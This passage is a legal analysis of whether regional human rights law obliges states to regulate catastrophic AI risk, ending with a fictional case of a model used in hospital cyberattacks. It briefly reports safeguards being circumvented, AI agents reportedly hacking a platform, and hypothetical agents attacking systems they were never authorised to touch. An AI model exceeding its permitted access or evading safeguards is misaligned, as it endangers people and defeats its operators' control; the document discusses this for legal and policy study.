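Twenty-five states have ratified the American Convention, and two have since given notice to leave. Trinidad and Tobago gave notice in 1998 because it wanted to carry out death sentences without waiting for the Inter-American bodies. Venezuela's withdrawal took effect in September 2013. In 2019 Juan Guaidó, the opposition leader whom the OAS recognised as interim president, ratified the Convention again with retroactive effect.

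Venezuela argued that Guaidó never represented the state, but in August 2025 the Inter-American Court accepted his ratification and ruled that the Convention still bound Venezuela. Briceño, Dávila and colleagues, who represented the victims in the case, call the Court's solution "legally unassailable" in *The Jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights over Venezuela*. Without Venezuela, the Convention has 23 parties, the figure in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

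According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Annual Report 2024* (2025), 20 states had accepted the Court's power to decide cases against them, including Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico. Dominica, Grenada and Jamaica are parties to the American Convention on Human Rights but have not accepted that power.

Peru may be the next to leave. It has lost more than 60 judgments at the Court, and Keiko Fujimori, who became president in July 2026, said during her campaign that she would take Peru out of it if necessary. In October her justice minister said the government had not discussed leaving, according to La República's *Ministro Ernesto Álvarez descarta salida de la Corte IDH* (2026). Correo's *Ministro Ernesto Álvarez* reports that the government instead wants a "deep reform" of the Inter-American system. A state must give a year's notice to leave the Convention, and it remains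 responsible for what it did before the withdrawal took effect.

Every African Union member except Morocco is a party to the African Charter, and 34 of them have joined the protocol that created the African Court. But individuals and organisations can sue a state directly in the Court only if the state has made a declaration allowing it. Twelve states have made one, but five withdrew theirs: Rwanda in 2016, Tanzania in 2019, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire in 2020, and Tunisia in 2025. That left Burkina Faso, The Gambia, Ghana, Guinea-Bissau, Malawi, Mali and Niger.

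The organisations in the Abidjan toxic waste case sued in 2016. Côte d'Ivoire withdrew its declaration four years later, so they could not bring the same case directly to the Court today. They could still complain to the African Commission, which accepts complaints against any party to the Charter and may take a case to the Court against any of the 34 states. The Commission has rarely used this power, but it did use it for the Ogiek, a people whom Kenya had evicted from their forest, and won in 2017.

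Europe's rules are simpler. Every member of the Council of Europe must join the European Convention and accept claims from individuals. Russia, which the Council expelled in 2022, is the only state to have left since Greece's military government withdrew in 1969. Greece later rejoined.

### Where the developers are

| State | Regional text on the right to life | Who hears an individual's complaint | Strongest outcome |
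|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada | American Declaration | Inter-American Commission | Recommendations |
| China | None | Nobody at regional level | None |
| United Kingdom, France | European Convention | European Court | Binding judgment |
| Brazil, Chile, Mexico | American Convention | Inter-American Commission, then the Court if the Commission refers the case | Binding judgment |
| Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa | African Charter | African Commission, then the Court if the Commission refers the case | Binding judgment |

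The states that accept the broadest duties to people abroad are mostly not the ones where companies build advanced AI. The AI developers Google DeepMind and Mistral have their headquarters in London and Paris, so anyone they harmed in another country would have to contend with the reasoning in *Duarte Agostinho*.

Latin American and African governments must still protect people on their own territory, including from products that foreign companies sell there. This duty does not depend on jurisdiction abroad. American companies also run large data centres in Brazil, Chile and Mexico. If a company trained or operated a dangerous model in one of these centres, the host country would arguably be a state of origin under the 2017 test.

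China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it, so the UN Human Rights Committee's rule on foreseeable harm abroad does not bind China by treaty either.

### The American Declaration

Canada joined the OAS in 1990 and has not signed the American Convention. The United States signed it in 1977, but the Senate never approved it. The Inter-American Commission nevertheless accepts petitions against both countries and judges those petitions under the American Declaration of 1948.

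Whether the Declaration binds anyone has been disputed for decades. In 1988 Colombia asked the Inter-American Court whether it could interpret the Declaration in an advisory opinion. The United States replied that the Declaration was a noble statement of aspirations that was not drafted as a legal instrument and lacked the necessary precision.

In July 1989, in Advisory Opinion OC-10/89, the Court held that the Declaration, though not a treaty, is a source of international obligations for OAS members. It reasoned from the OAS Charter, a treaty that every member has ratified. The Charter refers to fundamental human rights without listing them, and the members had since treated the Declaration as the list and given the Commission the job of applying it.

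The argument that the OAS Charter makes the American Declaration binding depends on what states did after 1948. The United States can say that it never agreed to this, and it repeats that position in its replies to petitions. In 2001 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the Commission's finding in favour of Juan Raul Garza, a prisoner awaiting execution, because the Commission's recommendations do not bind the United States.

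The Inter-American Court has since built on its 1989 opinion. Its climate opinion covers all OAS members, including the United States and Canada, as Blackstone Chambers, a set of English barristers, points out. The Court interpreted Article I of the Declaration alongside Article 4 of the Convention, so in its view enhanced due diligence on climate change applies to those two countries too.

The Commission has applied the duty to protect life from killings by private individuals to the United States. In 1999 Jessica Lenahan's estranged husband took their three daughters in breach of a court order. She called the police in Castle Rock, Colorado, repeatedly for hours, and they did little. The girls were later found dead in his truck. The Supreme Court held in 2005 that she had no constitutional right to have the order enforced. In 2011 the Commission found that the United States had failed to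 act with due diligence and violated the girls' right to life under the Declaration.

Two petitions about industrial hazards are closer to a case on AI. In 2005, residents of Mossville, a historic African American community in Louisiana surrounded by 14 industrial plants, petitioned the Commission over toxic pollution that the authorities had permitted. In 2010 the Commission agreed to examine their claims about equality and private life, but not their right-to-life claim. A chemical company has since bought out most of the residents. The Commission appears not to have ruled on the merits, 21 years after the petition.

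The other petition concerns a license that the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave a company to extract uranium by pumping chemicals into the ground at Church Rock and Crownpoint in New Mexico. Eastern Navajo Diné Against Uranium Mining, a local group, feared for the aquifer that supplies drinking water there. The group lost in a federal appeals court in 2010 and petitioned the Inter-American Commission in 2011. The Inter-American Commission accepted the petition in 2021 and appears not to have decided it.

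The Navajo petition resembles a possible AI claim because it challenges a licence for an activity that had not yet harmed anyone. But the Commission took ten years just to decide that it could examine the petition. A petition about a new AI model could be obsolete before the Commission began examining it.

If the danger is urgent, petitioners can ask for precautionary measures. The Commission then decides whether to ask the state to protect people from serious and irreparable harm while it considers the matter. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the Commission received 1,969 requests for precautionary measures that year, 110 of them about the United States and 14 about Canada. It granted 73 across the region. The United States does not regard these measures as binding either, and the Commission cannot take it to the Court.

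### Washington and the OAS in 2026

The United States remained an OAS member in late 2026, although relations were poor. In January President Trump ordered withdrawal from a long list of international bodies, but the OAS was not among them. News Americas' *U.S. Withdraws From International Organizations Including In The Caribbean And Latin American* (2026) reports that the list included the UN climate convention and the UN's economic commission for Latin America.

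The pressure since then has mostly been financial. ABC Color's *La OEA afronta tensiones financieras y presiones en vísperas de su asamblea* (2026) reports that a week before the OAS general assembly in June, Washington had not paid its contribution of about 47 million dollars, close to half of the organisation's running costs. Diario Libre's *La OEA abre su Asamblea General bajo la sombra de Donald Trump* (2026) gives a figure of 28 million, or 30 per cent of members' dues. The proposed American budget for 2027 had no separate line for the OAS, but an unnamed State Department spokesperson said it was one of seven organisations the government still meant to fund.

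Americas Quarterly's *The OAS's Existential Challenge* (2026) warned in June that Washington was threatening to leave the OAS. But Exame's *Escudo das Américas, aliança criada por Trump, pressiona OEA* (2026) reports that in November the United States was leading a group of 12 countries that wanted the OAS to invoke a 1947 defence treaty against drug trafficking. The administration evidently finds the organisation useful for security.

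These disputes matter for human rights because the Commission gets 58 per cent of its budget from the OAS's regular fund. Late US payments could lengthen its already long delays. If the United States left the OAS, which takes two years' notice, it would also leave the Charter on which the Court based the Declaration's legal force.

### How much weight each text carries

All three treaty systems clearly provide that a judgment binds the state that lost the case. The dispute is about whether, and how firmly, the courts' and commissions' other publications bind states.

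The Inter-American Court requires national authorities to apply domestic law in line with the American Convention as the Court interprets it, a doctrine called conventionality control. It set out the doctrine in 2006 in a case about Luis Almonacid, a Chilean teacher whom police shot in September 1973, days after the military coup. Chilean judges had closed the domestic case under an amnesty the military government granted in 1978. The Court held that judges must check such laws against both the Convention and the Court's interpretation of it.

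The Court later extended the duty from judges to all public authorities. In a 2014 opinion on migrant children, it added that these authorities must also use its advisory opinions. The doctrine is not in the text of the Convention. The Court derived it from the duty to adapt national law and the general rule that a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

An advisory opinion lacks the force of a judgment, but the Court will read the Convention the same way when a victim's case reaches it, and will ask why the national authorities did not do the same. A government deciding whether to regulate a dangerous industry can therefore use the opinion to predict fairly reliably how it would fare in court.

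*The Inter-American Court of Human Rights’ Doctrine of Conventionality Control* (2026), a survey by the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development, describes how contested the doctrine is. The International Law Commission holds that international rulings do not create binding precedent unless a specific instrument or rule provides for it. It gave conventionality control as a possible example of such a rule, but noted that some states in the Americas accept the doctrine and several doubt it.

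In April 2019, Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Paraguay jointly declared that Inter-American rulings affect only the parties to the litigation. Brazil told the United Nations in 2024 that conventionality control does not create formally binding precedent. Colombia has since taken the opposite position, telling the Inter-American Court during the climate proceedings that the Court's case law binds every state in the system.

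General Comment 3 has less legal authority. The African Charter empowers the Commission to interpret its articles and formulate principles, but not to bind states by doing so. The African Court interprets the Charter independently, and no African doctrine requires national judges to follow the Commission. The comment matters in practice because the Commission will apply it to complaints against any of the Charter's 54 parties.

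European law has nothing quite like conventionality control. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires British judges to take the European Court's rulings into account, but not necessarily to follow them. The Court's advisory opinions are expressly non-binding.

### What national judges do with advisory opinions

The clearest test of the Court's advisory opinions before the climate opinion concerned same-sex marriage. In an opinion requested by Costa Rica and published in January 2018, the Inter-American Court held that states must open marriage to same-sex couples. Benz (2024), in *The Advisory Function of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights*, describes how a candidate won the first round of Costa Rica's presidential election after threatening to leave the Convention over the opinion. He lost the runoff, and later that year Costa Rica's Constitutional Chamber struck down the ban and gave the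 legislature 18 months to act. Same-sex marriage became lawful in May 2020.

Ecuador's Constitutional Court reached the same result in 2019 by five votes to four, although Ecuador's constitution defined marriage as between a man and a woman. It held that advisory opinions bind Ecuadorian authorities. Peru's Constitutional Tribunal had treated advisory opinions as binding in 2007. In 2020, however, it refused by four votes to three to recognise a gay couple's foreign marriage, and the judges who rejected the claim denied that the opinion was binding.

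Mexico's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the Inter-American Court's advisory opinions carry high authority but do not bind Mexican judges. It also ruled that the content of an opinion becomes binding if the Inter-American Court uses it in a judgment or the Mexican Supreme Court adopts it in a binding precedent.

On that approach, the parts of the environment opinion that the Inter-American Court has already used in judgments such as La Oroya would bind Mexican judges where they favour the individual. The firearms opinion is too recent for the Court to have relied on it much in judgments. A lawyer with an AI claim in Mexico would do better to start from the judgments on fireworks and smelters, and use the opinions to explain them.

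Judges have taken up the climate opinion quickly. IGSD's *Judicial Responses to the Advisory Opinion from the Inter-American Court* (2026) lists nine decisions up to September 2026 that engage with the recent climate opinions of international courts. The most useful decision came from Costa Rica's Constitutional Chamber on 16 June 2026. Mario Peña Chacón had challenged a decree on environmental impact assessments because it did not require developers to consider climate change.

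The government replied that project-level assessments had to wait for land-use plans and local data. The Chamber rejected this, holding that the administration's lack of data does not excuse the state from its duties. It cited the climate opinion to apply enhanced due diligence and gave the government 18 months to write climate change into its licensing rules. The judges relied on Costa Rica's own constitution for the right to a healthy environment and used the opinion only for the standard of care.

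The argument about missing data is the part that would carry over to AI. A government could easily say that it cannot require safety assessments until people agree on how to measure the danger. The Chamber responded to the argument by ordering the government in its case to produce the methods.

Other courts in the region have gone further on the facts while saying less about the law:

- In July 2025 a Colombian administrative court recognised the Santurbán highland wetland as a holder of rights and banned new mining licences there.
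- In August 2025 a federal judge in Porto Alegre, Brazil, suspended the licences of a coal mine and a power station until the authorities considered their effect on the climate. The judge expressly applied conventionality control.
- In February 2026 Mexico's Supreme Court cited the opinion as persuasive in a case about a national park, stressed precaution and a reversed burden of proof, and sent the case back for a new trial.

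Chile's Constitutional Court dismissed on procedural grounds a challenge to a law that speeds up permits, and only the dissenting judges relied on the Inter-American Court's opinion. In a climate case brought by two Indigenous houses, a Canadian federal court cited the International Court of Justice but not the Inter-American Court, although Canada is one of the states the Inter-American opinion addresses.

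Judges outside the region have no duty to follow the opinion, but some have cited it. The European Court did so in *Greenpeace Nordic*. The Hague District Court then cited it in January 2026, when it ordered the Netherlands to set stronger climate targets and protect the Caribbean island of Bonaire. A Paris court cited it in June in a ruling on the oil company TotalEnergies.

All of these decisions concern the environment. IGSD, which campaigns for climate action, collects rulings that cite the opinions, not cases in which judges ignored them. The decisions show that an advisory opinion can change a government's duties within a year, at least where national law already supports the change.

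### Do states comply?

The Inter-American Commission has a weak record of securing compliance. Of the 156 merits reports whose follow-up it described for 2025, states had complied fully with 8.3 per cent (about 13 reports) and partly with 62.8 per cent. A petitioner who won against the United States would probably get a published finding and perhaps some changes in policy.

The Inter-American Court has found full compliance and closed the case in only a small minority of its cases. This share understates the Court's influence, because it often orders many measures and keeps a case open until the state has carried out all of them. States usually pay compensation more readily than they change laws or prosecute officials.

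Sarayaku is a community in the Ecuadorian Amazon where an oil company buried more than 1,400 kilograms of explosives for seismic surveys. In 2012 the Inter-American Court held that Ecuador had put the residents' lives at grave risk, although the explosives had not killed anyone. It ordered the state to remove the explosives and to consult the community about future projects. According to Sarayaku (2026), the community told the Court in June 2026 that Ecuador still had not carried out fundamental measures. That is the community's own account, but the Court was still supervising the case 14 years after its judgment.

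Some states have openly refused to comply with orders of the Inter-American Court. In 2017 Argentina's Supreme Court declined to revoke a civil judgment against two journalists, saying that the Inter-American Court had no power to order it to do so. The matter was settled with a note on the judgment recording that it was incompatible with the Convention. In December 2023 Peru released former president Alberto Fujimori from prison in defiance of an order from the Inter-American Court.

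The African Court does worse. By its own account in 2021, states had fully complied with fewer than one in ten of its decisions.

The European system has stronger means of enforcing judgments. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member governments, supervises each judgment until it is satisfied that the state has complied, and can send a state that refuses to comply back to the Court. It has done so twice, against Azerbaijan and Turkey, over the imprisonment of government critics. Yet more than 40 per cent of the previous decade's leading judgments, those that expose a new or general problem, were still awaiting full implementation in 2024, according to the European Implementation Network, a campaign group.

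Wealthy democracies also resist human rights rulings. After the older Swiss women won in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared in June 2024 that Switzerland was already doing enough. The Committee of Ministers disagreed and kept the case open. Agence Europe's *European Court of Human Rights celebrates a “very productive” 2025* (2026) reports that several European Union governments are challenging the Court's rulings on migration.

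Britain's position is the most important of these for AI, because Britain hosts one of the world's leading developers. Two of its main right-wing parties, the Conservatives and Reform UK, have promised to leave the European Convention if they win power. A state can leave on six months' notice, and Britain would then be under no regional human rights court.

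## What have regional bodies and scholars said about AI and the right to life?

Of the regional bodies in the Americas and Africa, the African Commission has written the most about AI and the right to life, nearly all of it about weapons. Three law professors in Hong Kong have made the fullest argument that the right to life obliges states to prevent an AI catastrophe, but they relied more on European and United Nations sources than on Inter-American or African ones.

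### Human control over weapons

The African Commission first addressed new weapons technology under the right to life in General Comment 3, in 2015. Under paragraph 31, police officers who use advanced technology must stay personally in control of the actual use of force. Under paragraph 35, armies should consider using new weapons in war, such as remote-controlled aircraft, only if these weapons better protect the lives of the people affected. The same paragraph adds that any machine that selects human targets or uses force should be under "meaningful human control".

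The Commission did not define that phrase, which could mean that a person has to approve every strike or only that somebody can switch the system off.

Both paragraphs govern the use of force by police or soldiers, so they do not cover a company's AI system that kills people outside policing and war. A claimant could borrow the idea that a human must be able to stop a machine before it kills, but would have to base the state's duty on paragraph 41, which covers dangers that private actors create.

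### The African Commission's study of AI

In February 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights decided to examine AI more widely. Its *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021) recognised that AI and robotics present "both opportunities and perils" for human rights. Commissioner Solomon Dersso led the work, with technical help from Thompson Chengeta, a law professor who has written extensively on autonomous weapons.

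The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights released its *Draft Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* for public comment on 8 April 2025, according to the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL, 2025). The Commission appears not to have adopted a final version, so a government could fairly object if a claimant cited the draft as the Commission's settled view.

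The right-to-life chapter of the African Commission's *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025) starts from the duty to prevent arbitrary killings by private actors as well as officials. It describes this duty as especially important for AI because private actors do so much to develop and deploy lethal systems. Most of the chapter concerns autonomous weapons. It expresses doubt that such weapons can tell fighters from civilians, and concern that nobody will be held responsible for unlawful deaths. It also warns that facial recognition may misidentify people of colour as targets.

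They argue that police officers may kill only to save life, that judging this takes human intuition, and that the law therefore excludes algorithmic decisions on lethal force "without exception". Their position goes further than General Comment 3, which requires an officer to control the release of force but does not forbid software from informing the decision.

In the passage closest to catastrophic AI risk, the drafters warn that terrorists could obtain lethal AI and give this as a reason for strong regulation. They seem to have had weapons in mind, and they did not discuss a general-purpose AI model that helps someone design a pathogen, although the same reasoning would apply to such a model.

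The drafters also state that the duty to protect people from arbitrary killing applies across borders, because states and armed groups use lethal AI across borders. They cite paragraph 14 of General Comment 3, which refers only to "certain obligations to protect" people abroad. A claimant would do better to rely on the General Comment's wording.

The chapter also lists ways AI could save lives, including bomb disposal, medical diagnosis, disaster response and cars that avoid collisions. The drafters connect these to the Commission's idea of a dignified life. A government that preferred light regulation could therefore argue that it too was protecting life.

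In the right-to-life chapter, the drafters cited a dozen paragraphs of General Comment 3 but not paragraph 41, which a claimant would most need if a company lost control of an AI system. Neither that chapter nor the later one on obligations covers a system that escapes its operators and kills many people. When the drafters write about human control, they mean a person's control over a weapon.

### Duties for states and companies

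The chapter on obligations is more general, and some of it would apply to any dangerous AI system. Under it, states must ensure that they do not contribute to human rights abuses by developing, deploying or exporting AI, and they should pass laws that provide for transparency, accountability and redress. The reference to exports is consistent with the Inter-American Court's later view that a state must assess arms transfers before allowing them.

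The drafters write that the African Charter's duties of individuals, such as the duty not to endanger public safety, can also bind technology developers, including companies. No African court has held that these duties bind companies. Even if the drafters are right, only national courts could enforce such a duty against a company.

The drafters conclude that existing law leaves gaps. They recommend that the Commission issue two declarations, one on civilian AI and one on military AI, then write a model law that states could adapt. They recommend that the African Union eventually adopt a framework convention, a treaty that sets broad principles and leaves the details to later agreements. They also want independent national regulators, and human rights impact assessments before developers build or deploy AI.

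*Comments and Input*, by ICNL and four African organisations, criticised the draft for vagueness. The groups said the part on civil and political rights gives no specific examples of how AI has affected those rights in Africa. This is a fair criticism of the right-to-life chapter, which describes no African incident. They also objected that the drafters recommend the Council of Europe's AI convention as a model without assessing it, and call for new laws without closely examining existing ones. The groups did not ask for more on large-scale accidents either, and when they called AI an "existential threat", they meant a threat to privacy rights.

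### Military AI and the right to peace

In 2025 the Commission also gave the United Nations Secretary-General its views on military AI. Dersso (2025), in *Submission of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' Focal Point*, argues that Article 23 of the African Charter, which protects the right of peoples to peace and security, gives states an "affirmative duty" to ensure that AI systems do not contribute to conflict. The Commission had previously applied Article 23 to invasion and occupation, so a duty to prevent AI from making war more likely would extend the article's scope.

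Dersso fears that AI could make governments and armed groups more willing to fight and could escalate violence once it starts. This is the closest the Commission has come to addressing mass death caused by AI, and it concerns war rather than accidents. The submission mentions the erosion of human oversight, but not a system that acts against its operators' wishes. Its examples are the jamming of satellite navigation in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, which affected flights, and the use of armed drones by an Islamic State group in West Africa. Dersso adds that the minerals for military AI often come from African mines that already fuel conflict.

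The submission lists "precaution" as a principle alongside distinction and proportionality, where it means an army's duty under the laws of war to take care to spare civilians. A claimant should therefore not cite it as support for the precautionary principle.

Shorter statements on AI by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights concern other harms. In August 2025 the Commission warned about threats to Indigenous peoples' traditional knowledge, land rights and privacy. CIPESA's *A Fresh Continental Resolution Flags Rising Repression, Digital Interference* (2026) reports that a Commission resolution on the year's elections named AI and disinformation as risks to fair voting.

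### The Inter-American Commission's hearing

The Inter-American Commission held a regional hearing on AI and human rights at its 192nd session, in early 2025. TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights group, attended as an observer. Its account, *Artificial intelligence and human rights*, describes a discussion of opaque algorithms, discrimination and the need to apply existing Inter-American standards to AI. It also records the view that wholly new regulation is unnecessary. The drafters in Africa, by contrast, wanted a new treaty.

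The Commission then asked civil society for recommendations, and 17 organisations sent a joint set. They asked it to take up United Nations standards on impact assessments, independent audits and bans on high-risk uses, mostly for AI that governments adopt. They listed expression, health, work, privacy and education among the affected rights, but not the right to life, although TEDIC itself campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons.

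Academic work on the Inter-American system has a similar focus. Del Campo (2025), in *Emerging Technologies and Human Rights*, reviews the system's standards for new technologies under four headings: privacy, expression, equality and due process.

Because of this silence, a claimant has no regional statement on catastrophic AI risk to quote. A government could also cite it as a sign that nobody thinks the right to life requires action on AI disasters, but that would be a weak argument. The hearing dealt with harms that people in the region already experience, and the Inter-American Court did not set out states' duties on gun trafficking until Mexico asked.

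The clearest statement by a senior human rights official comes from outside the regional systems. Farge reports in *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose 'existential risk'* that the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that he shared industry insiders' concern about an existential risk to humanity. He called for "cast-iron guarantees" and asked the countries that host AI to agree on red lines. The speech binds no state, but it makes it harder for a government to claim it had never heard of the danger.

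### The argument for a duty to regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, address the question that the regional bodies have left alone. They argue that states must regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Druzin had earlier signed a public statement warning of that risk. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI might destroy humanity, and nobody knows how likely this is. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.
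2. The precautionary principle applies outside environmental law. Treaties on chemicals and genetically modified organisms contain it, World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on food safety allow provisional measures when evidence is insufficient, and European Union courts have extended it to health and consumer safety.
3. Precaution obliges states to act and does not merely allow them to. They rely on the 2011 law of the sea opinion, which made precaution part of due diligence, and on a case about electronic cigarettes, in which the European Union's top court said that lawmakers had to act once they had serious scientific information about possible risks.
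4. The right to life protects people from more than the state's own agents. It covers dangers from companies and natural disasters, so it would also cover a rogue AI system, and a state owes the duty to people abroad whom an activity on its territory threatens.
5. The danger need not be certain or imminent. The UN Human Rights Committee requires states to address "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody dies.

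They conclude that states must continually assess the risk and set up a legal framework for licensing, security and supervision, borrowing the European Court's language from its cases on dangerous activities. They also think developers should have to show their products are safe before selling them, because developers hold the information. They concede that generally reversing the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support.

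The argument about people abroad is weaker than they suggest. They say the Inter-American Court's environment opinion "clearly" extends to any threat to life from a state's territory, including AI. The Court limited its test to environmental damage, so extending it to other threats is an inference, though a reasonable one. They also do not address *Duarte Agostinho*, in which the European Court had rejected the same approach in April 2024.

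*Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) gives limited support to arguments that the right to life covers distant threats. The Human Rights Committee considered the danger that rising seas would make islands in the Torres Strait uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years, but it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from an AI system that nobody has yet built.

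Most of their regional sources are European. They cite the environment opinion for duties to people abroad and for precaution, but the paragraphs they cite for precaution are about jurisdiction. They cite General Comment 3 only in a footnote on killing in armed conflict, though paragraph 41, on unintended harm, would have supported their argument better. They also do not use the climate opinion's enhanced due diligence standard, which would support their view that a graver danger calls for more care.

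### Precaution outside environmental law

The most contested point in the argument is whether precaution is a general rule of international law. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge the contrary authorities, mostly in footnotes. In 1998 the WTO's appeal body said that the precautionary principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel said that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general or customary rule. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that in general international law the principle covers only the environment.

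The treaties on chemicals and modified organisms show that states accept precaution for particular products, but a government could argue that states write the precautionary principle into a treaty when they want it to apply, and that no treaty does so for AI.

A claimant can avoid much of this dispute by relying on the right to life alone. The European and Inter-American courts already require states to regulate and inspect dangerous activities, even without proof that disaster is near. To use that case law, a claimant needs evidence that the activity is dangerous but does not need to invoke a general precautionary principle.

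### How much would a state have to do?

Lawyers who accept the precautionary principle disagree about what it requires. James Crawford, then a judge at the International Court of Justice, wrote in 2019 that precaution can be read as a justification for regulating under uncertainty. On that reading, it would help a government defend strict AI rules against a trade complaint. WTO judges have allowed governments to rely on respected minority scientific opinion in health policy. But this reading would give no help to a citizen whose government wanted no AI rules.

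Critics also say that the precautionary principle gives no direction. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the principle can forbid regulation, inaction "and every step in between", because each carries some risk. Slower AI development, for example, might delay medicines that would save lives. The law professor John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain while its existential risk is disputed, so governments should wait until they know more.

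Druzin and colleagues answer that Sunstein supports strong precautions against a catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a good answer to Sunstein but only a partial one to McGinnis. A better reply is that a government can repeal an excessive rule but may be unable to regain control of an AI system. Repeal would come too late for patients who had died waiting for a medicine, so this reply justifies rules for the most dangerous systems better than it justifies a general slowdown.

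The paper leaves the form of regulation to other scholars, but a claimant must name a reasonable step, and "regulate extinction risk" is too general to count as one. A government could pass a weak reporting law and say it had complied. The European formula on licensing and supervision gives a court something more definite to check.

Del Campo raises a different concern, that risk-based rules can leave companies to identify dangers the law has not defined and give both companies and regulators wide discretion. Measures against those dangers may then restrict privacy or free expression. For example, a rule requiring AI companies to look for would-be attackers could lead them to monitor ordinary users. Del Campo accepts that companies are often best placed to know about the harm, which is a reason to keep their duties but define them more precisely.

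### When experts disagree

Druzin and colleagues divide risks into those that scientists agree exist, those whose likelihood is unclear, and those whose existence scientists dispute. They put extinction by AI in the third group, where plausible indications of risk are hardest to show and a survey of worried researchers adds little.

The paper describes how a disaster might happen, using an example from a standard textbook in which a system told to minimise human suffering concludes that it should end the human race. The example explains the problem of giving a machine the right goal, but it is a thought experiment. The paper also argues that allowing extinction would be disproportionate because no legitimate aim could ever justify it. That is true of extinction itself, but a court would be judging a decision to accept some unknown chance of it.

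Incidents are stronger evidence. The High Commissioner's office said that a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face, suggested that AI abilities were advancing faster than safeguards. The incident supports the claim that AI agents can do serious damage their developers did not intend, though it does not show that AI could end humanity.

A claimant would therefore do better to allege a smaller disaster than extinction, such as an attack on a city's water supply or hospitals, which is easier to describe and to test for. The right to life protects each person, so a state may breach it by ignoring a danger to a few thousand people.

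## Would a state that hosts an AI developer be in breach?

Suppose such an attack happens. A company in State A trains a powerful AI model and sells access to it from servers there. State A shares a border and a power grid with State B. The states and the attack are fictional, but the evidence about AI that their officials could have read is real.

In March 2026 a state laboratory that has tested the model with the company's consent tells A's interior ministry that the model can find and exploit flaws in software that runs hospitals and power networks. The testers got around its safeguards in a day. In April two of the company's engineers write to the ministry with the same concern. The ministry does not reply, and the company releases the model in May. In September the model takes part in an attack that shuts down eleven hospitals and part of the shared grid for four days. The attack kills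 48 people in A and 22 in B, most of them patients on life support or waiting for emergency surgery.

State A punishes hacking and sets basic security rules for hospitals. It has no rules on licensing or testing AI models, or on reporting incidents.

In the misuse scenario, criminals trick the model into doing most of the break-ins. In the accident scenario, the company's own AI agents attack systems that nobody told them to touch while looking for security flaws.

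The people who died in A were on its territory, so A owed them protection under any of the three treaties. Their families would first have to seek a remedy in A's own courts, which the Portuguese applicants in *Duarte Agostinho* did not do. This section assumes that the families have done so, and that A and B are both parties to the treaty under discussion and accept its court's jurisdiction.

### What the government of State A knew

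The second International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). The experts described growing concern about the use of AI in cyberattacks and biological weapons (Security Management, *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*).

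Some governments have also circulated the document. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) names Australia's representative on the panel and offers the findings as a basis for policy. A government that does this cannot claim it was unaware of the danger.

A would have a weak excuse if it argued that nobody told it what to do. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the experts made no specific policy recommendations, but human rights law leaves the choice of measures to the state, and A chose none.

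Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, provided more direct evidence. In December 2025 it reported that the best models could complete about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth two years earlier, and that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested.

Developers made similar admissions. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each tightened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help people with little training make biological weapons. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were backed by a government had used its model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations.

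State A's best evidence comes from the same international report. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes the experts' conclusion that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. This supports State A only in the accident version, because the experts also found that AI can already help human attackers at several stages of an attack.

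The finding also went out of date quickly. In July 2026, two months before the fictional attack, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. A state's duties change with new knowledge, so even if A's inaction was defensible when the company released the model in May, it would be much harder to defend in August.

According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the experts also concluded that commercial incentives discourage AI companies from being open about risks. A government that knows this cannot treat a company's silence as a sign that its AI is safe.

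How much the warnings prove depends on which rule the families invoke. The general reports do not identify which model is dangerous or what it might attack, so they do not show a real and immediate risk to particular people. However, they do show that a careful government would have looked into the danger and regulated it. A decision in the African case-law database run by IHRDA, a human rights organisation, extends the duty to protect life to "reasonably foreseeable threats".

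The laboratory's warning in March is far more specific because it names the model and the kind of system at risk. It resembles the experts' report on the Istanbul rubbish tip in *Öneryıldız*. The patients in A's hospitals are a large group, but so were the residents around Naples in *Cannavacciuolo*. With that warning, the families could probably also satisfy the real and immediate risk test. Without the warning, they would have to argue that A should have had testing rules that would have revealed the danger.

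### Do the environmental rules apply to an AI model?

The families in A would not need to rely on environmental rules under European law, because the duty to regulate that the European Court imposes on states covers any dangerous activity. They would have to persuade the Court that releasing the model was a dangerous activity, and the March warning is good evidence that it was. A would reply that a general-purpose model is more like a computer than a rubbish tip, since most people use it harmlessly.

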